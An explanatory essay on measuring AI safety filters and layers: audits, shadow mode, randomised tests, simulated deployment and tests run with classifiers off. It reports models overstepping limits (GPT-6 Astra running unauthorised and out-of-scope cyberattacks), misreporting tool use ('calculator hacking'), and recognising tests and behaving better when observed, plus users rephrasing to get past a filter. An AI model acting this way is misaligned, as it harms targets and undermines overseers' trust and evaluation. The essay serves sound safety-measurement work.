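The log of blocked responses can't show what share of leaks the filter catches. It shows that 90% of the blocks were right, but it would look the same if the filter had missed no leaks (catching 100%) or 16,200 of them (catching 10%). Blocks could also rise from one month to the next either because the filter has improved or because the generator is writing more leaks.

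The shop can measure the size of the reduction from the log if it keeps the blocked text and someone reads it. The filter stopped 1,800 leaks per million responses, which lowered the leak rate by 0.18 percentage points. The shop needs the audit to tell whether the filter stopped most of the leaks or only a small share of them.

Larger audits narrow the range slowly. If staff read 50,000 responses and found 20 leaks, the range would be 74% to 88%. If they read 5,000 and found none, they could claim with 95% confidence only that the filter caught at least 75%.

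An automatic judge makes large audits practical but has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will produce about 5 false alarms in 5,000 responses, more than the 2 real leaks. Staff can check everything the judge flags, but they won't see the leaks the judge misses. A judge with the same blind spots as the filter would miss the leaks the audit is supposed to find.

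The shop can also audit a larger share of the risky responses. Suppose the filter gives every response a risk score, and the 20,000 delivered responses with the highest scores contain 300 of the roughly 400 missed leaks. Staff read 2,500 responses from this group and 2,500 from the rest. To correct for the uneven sampling, they count each leak found in the risky group as 8 leaks and each one found elsewhere as 391. The standard error of the estimated number of missed leaks falls from about 280 to about 200. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from leaks that the filter scored as safe, which staff can't use its scores to find.

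### Customers who try again

A filter can catch most leaks and still let most customers get the information it is meant to block, if they can retry. Suppose 100 customers each ask for a neighbour's number, the generator always supplies it, and the filter has an 80% chance of catching each reply. If blocked customers rephrase up to four times, about 67 of the 100 eventually get the number.

The filter's log would contain about 269 correct blocks, and an auditor would still find that it caught 80% of leaks. But those 269 blocks kept the number from only 33 customers. The figure of 1,800 leaks stopped per million responses could be inflated in the same way. To find out, the shop has to link messages from the same customer and count how many customers eventually received a leak.

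### Shadow mode

A company considering a new layer can first run it in shadow mode, where the layer checks live traffic and records its verdicts but the system doesn't act on them. Im's condition C1, where the verifier's rejections had no effect, was a shadow mode with simulated customers. For a filter, shadow mode is a fixed-candidate comparison on current traffic, so a model update during the trial can't create a false difference between the arms.

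Suppose the shop runs a second filter in shadow mode on the 998,000 responses that the first one let through. The second filter flags 350 of them, and staff find that 150 of those contain leaks. Enforcing its verdicts would have stopped 150 more leaks and replaced 200 harmless replies with the fixed message. These figures show what the second filter adds to the first. To learn whether it could replace the first filter, the shop would also have to run it on the 2,000 blocked candidates.

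The trial also narrows the audit's estimate of the share of leaks the first filter caught, from 56% to 97% down to 56% to 92%, because the shop now knows of 150 leaks that the filter missed.

Companies can also use shadow mode to measure how often a classifier would interrupt ordinary users. Few ordinary users ask for anything seriously dangerous, so nearly all the flags may be false alarms. The flag rate is then a good measure of how often the classifier would interrupt people wrongly, but it shows almost nothing about how well the classifier protects against misuse, because one that never flagged anything would have a perfect score.

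Shadow mode can't show how customers would react to a block and, like any fixed-candidate comparison, it can't measure the effect of a safety instruction. It is also unsuitable for testing a filter that is already protecting people, because ignoring the filter's verdicts is the same as turning it off. Even with a new filter, the shop ends up with a list of leaks that it detected and delivered anyway, which is a good reason to keep the trial short.

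### Randomised live tests

In a live test, the shop randomly assigns customers to a system with or without the layer and compares what they receive. This estimates the layer's total effect, including what happens when customers rephrase or give up. Both arms run at the same time, so a model update affects them equally.

The shop should assign whole customers, rather than single messages, to the filtered or unfiltered arm. Otherwise, a customer whose first request is blocked might have the second assigned to the unfiltered arm and receive the leak there. The filter would look effective in the data even though it only delayed the leak by one message.

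In the audit example, the filter reduces leaks from about 0.22% of responses to 0.04%. By the standard formula, a live test would need about 6,300 responses in each arm to detect this difference, and more if many came from the same customers. About 14 leaks would reach customers in the unfiltered arm and 2 or 3 in the filtered arm. A company might accept that for some mild harms, but would be unlikely to accept it for instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

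When switching a layer off would be too dangerous, a company can compare it with a stricter version or with human review. This measures the layer's effect relative to that alternative. The company can also randomise only the doubtful candidates near the filter's threshold, if any harm they could cause is mild. The estimate applies to those candidates, and the filter may have a very different effect on clear cases.

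Even a large company may not have enough traffic to measure a layer's effect on very rare harms. If a layer halves the rate of a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations, detecting the difference would take about 470 million conversations in each arm. A small test that finds no harm in either arm is almost no evidence about the layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

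### Checks that never ran

A company can also try to judge its safety layers from existing records, which may seem easier. In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, Xu (2026) used such records to examine 13 automatic checks on an AI agent that builds interactive programs from users' requests. These checks test whether a program works, not whether it is safe, but the problems with judging them from records could easily affect safety filters too.

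Xu counted a program as broken if an AI judge had rejected it or a user had reported it as not working. Acceptable programs had passed the judge, gone public and drawn no complaints. A useful check should fire much more often on broken programs than on acceptable ones. These are five of the 13:

| Check | Fired on broken programs | Fired on acceptable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Script errors | 27% | 5% |
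| Engine metadata | 33% | 16% |
| Basic interaction | 21% | 23% |
| Editable settings | 99% | 100% |
| Blank screen | 0% | 0% |

Only the checks for script errors and engine metadata clearly separated the two groups after a correction for testing 13 checks at once. Two others showed weaker signs of a difference. The remaining nine had no detectable relationship with the outcome, and three of those never fired. In a separate set of 90 programs that people had labelled as blank, the blank-screen detector flagged none of them.

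Even the best check, the script-error check, could flag more working programs than broken ones in practice. If 10% of programs were broken, it would correctly flag 2.7% of all programs and wrongly flag 4.3%.

The system also skipped some checks when it classified a program as unsafe to run. Over four test runs, it did this for 144 of 895 broken programs and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. A check that requires running the program could therefore catch at most about 84% of the broken ones. The log recorded every skipped check as a pass. Xu recommends logging "did not run" separately from "ran and found nothing". If the shop's filter had the same fault, the log would not show it, but an audit of delivered responses would count the resulting leaks as misses.

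Xu's screen doesn't measure what each check adds to the others. Two checks that both separate broken from working programs might catch the same broken programs, like the shop's two filters. Finding out would require a record of which checks fired together on each program and the rule that turns their results into a decision, neither of which Xu had.

### A comparison that wasn't randomised

*Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes an eBay system that writes summaries for contesting payment disputes. The system generates several summaries and scores each with weighted checks for personal data, banned content, format and other rules. It returns the summary with the highest score, and stops early once one passes a threshold. A typical run reaches 91% compliance, but the system's own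 checks produce that score, so it isn't independent evidence of safety.

The main comparison covers how many disputes were won:

| Type of dispute | With the system | Control group | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 253 of 501 (50.5%) | 345 of 708 (48.7%) | +1.8 |
| Item not received | 46 of 152 (30.3%) | 191 of 840 (22.7%) | +7.5 |
| All | 301 of 659 (45.7%) | 536 of 1,548 (34.6%) | +11.0 |

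The overall difference is larger than the difference for either type of dispute because fraud disputes are won more often and make up about three quarters of the cases with the system but less than half of the control group. With the same mix of cases, the control group would have won about 43% of its disputes. The difference would then be about 3 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too uncertain to show an effect.

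Sundar and Morabia list case mix among several possible sources of bias, and they describe the results as associations because nothing shows that disputes were assigned at random. They also omit an ablation of the system because it would require validated records of individual requests, which they didn't have.

With those records, a tester could set the weight of one check to zero, rescore the stored candidates and see which one the system would have returned. This wouldn't work if the best stored candidate no longer passed the threshold, because the system would then have generated more candidates, which aren't in the records.

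### Simulating a deployment

Developers can regenerate replies to real conversations without showing the new replies to users. OpenAI researchers tested this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about which tools the new model had used. After the new model's release, the researchers graded real traffic the same way and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

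The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI also tests nine kinds of banned content with deliberately difficult prompts. For these, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes that large, while the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7.

Its predictions of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which rates those will be. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases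 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference from the original rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the live system, which they say they have since fixed.

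The study compared models, but developers could use the same set-up to measure a safety layer. They would regenerate replies to the same conversations with and without the layer, and no user would see either version. This would work even if the layer were a safety instruction. Generating both sets of replies in the same environment might also cancel some of the environment's errors. If the environment made a kind of misbehaviour 21 times too rare in both sets, the ratio between the two rates would still be right, but the layer would appear to prevent far fewer cases than it does.

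The method generates only one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to a refusal. The stored conversations also reflect whatever safety layers were active at the time. For example, if a user gave up after a block, there are no later messages to test.

Another advantage of simulated conversations is that models rarely identify them as tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real traffic, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

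Outsiders can run the same simulation with public data, though less accurately. The researchers repeated it on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

### Traces of the earlier model

A regenerated reply still follows messages that another model wrote. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that this matters when models judge whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use. Six models generated conversations based on real coding sessions, and each model judged all the results. The identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although ideally it would explain none. Every judge considered the conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

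They then removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the judging model rewrite them. The original model's identity still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation, with no clear decline as more messages were replaced.

This is consistent with OpenAI's more encouraging result. Williams and colleagues tested recognition by having GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations, so there was no other model's style to detect. They also made forecasts only within one family of models. The traces are probably a bigger problem for a developer that uses conversations from a competitor's model.

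This problem affects comparisons of a safety layer less, because both arms start from the same text with the same traces. But if the borrowed text makes a model suspect a test and behave more carefully, the model will do less harm in both arms, leaving less for the layer to prevent. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from models in the same family as the one being tested.

### Tests with the safeguards off

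Some of the most widely reported safety tests are run with safeguards deliberately switched off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one in September 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity were off. In a simulation, Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

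These figures compare three models, and AISI likewise summarises the finding as unsanctioned activity being more frequent in Astra than in earlier OpenAI models. The figures don't measure the effect of the classifiers, because that requires comparing runs with and without them, and Help Net Security reports no runs with the classifiers on. If the classifiers never increase this activity, they could lower Astra's rate by anything from 0 to 29.2 points. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that doesn't show how often they succeed.

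Testing a model with its classifiers disabled is useful because, with them on, a low rate could mean either that the model was harmless or that the classifiers were stopping it. AISI's *Incident Report*, on an earlier cyber evaluation, explains that the institute disables some filters to find out what models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. OpenAI says that AISI disabled the classifiers in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol "to measure underlying capability".

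AISI changed one safeguard in the Astra test by rewriting the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside that scope. Help Net Security doesn't report how often this happened, so the effect of the new wording is unclear. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

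A later AISI test shows how much the choice of task matters. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, with safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The same task could therefore reveal a large effect of safeguards on the Astra models but none on GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails even without them. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, partly because the simulated company had no security team to respond to an intrusion.

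Anthropic assessed incidents in which its own models took harmful actions during cyber tests, and says that the safeguards on its public models, including cyber classifiers, would have added a missing layer of defence. That is plausible, but the incidents can't confirm it, because those safeguards weren't in place. Anthropic also recreated one of the scenarios in a simulation and found that two newer models took harmful actions much less often than the original model. Like AISI's figures for Astra, this is a comparison between models.

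A tester could get a first estimate of the classifiers' effect by running them on stored transcripts from the tests in which they were off. This would show in how many runs they would have blocked something before the harm occurred, but not what the agent would have done after the block. Measuring the total effect requires new runs of the same simulation with the classifiers on.
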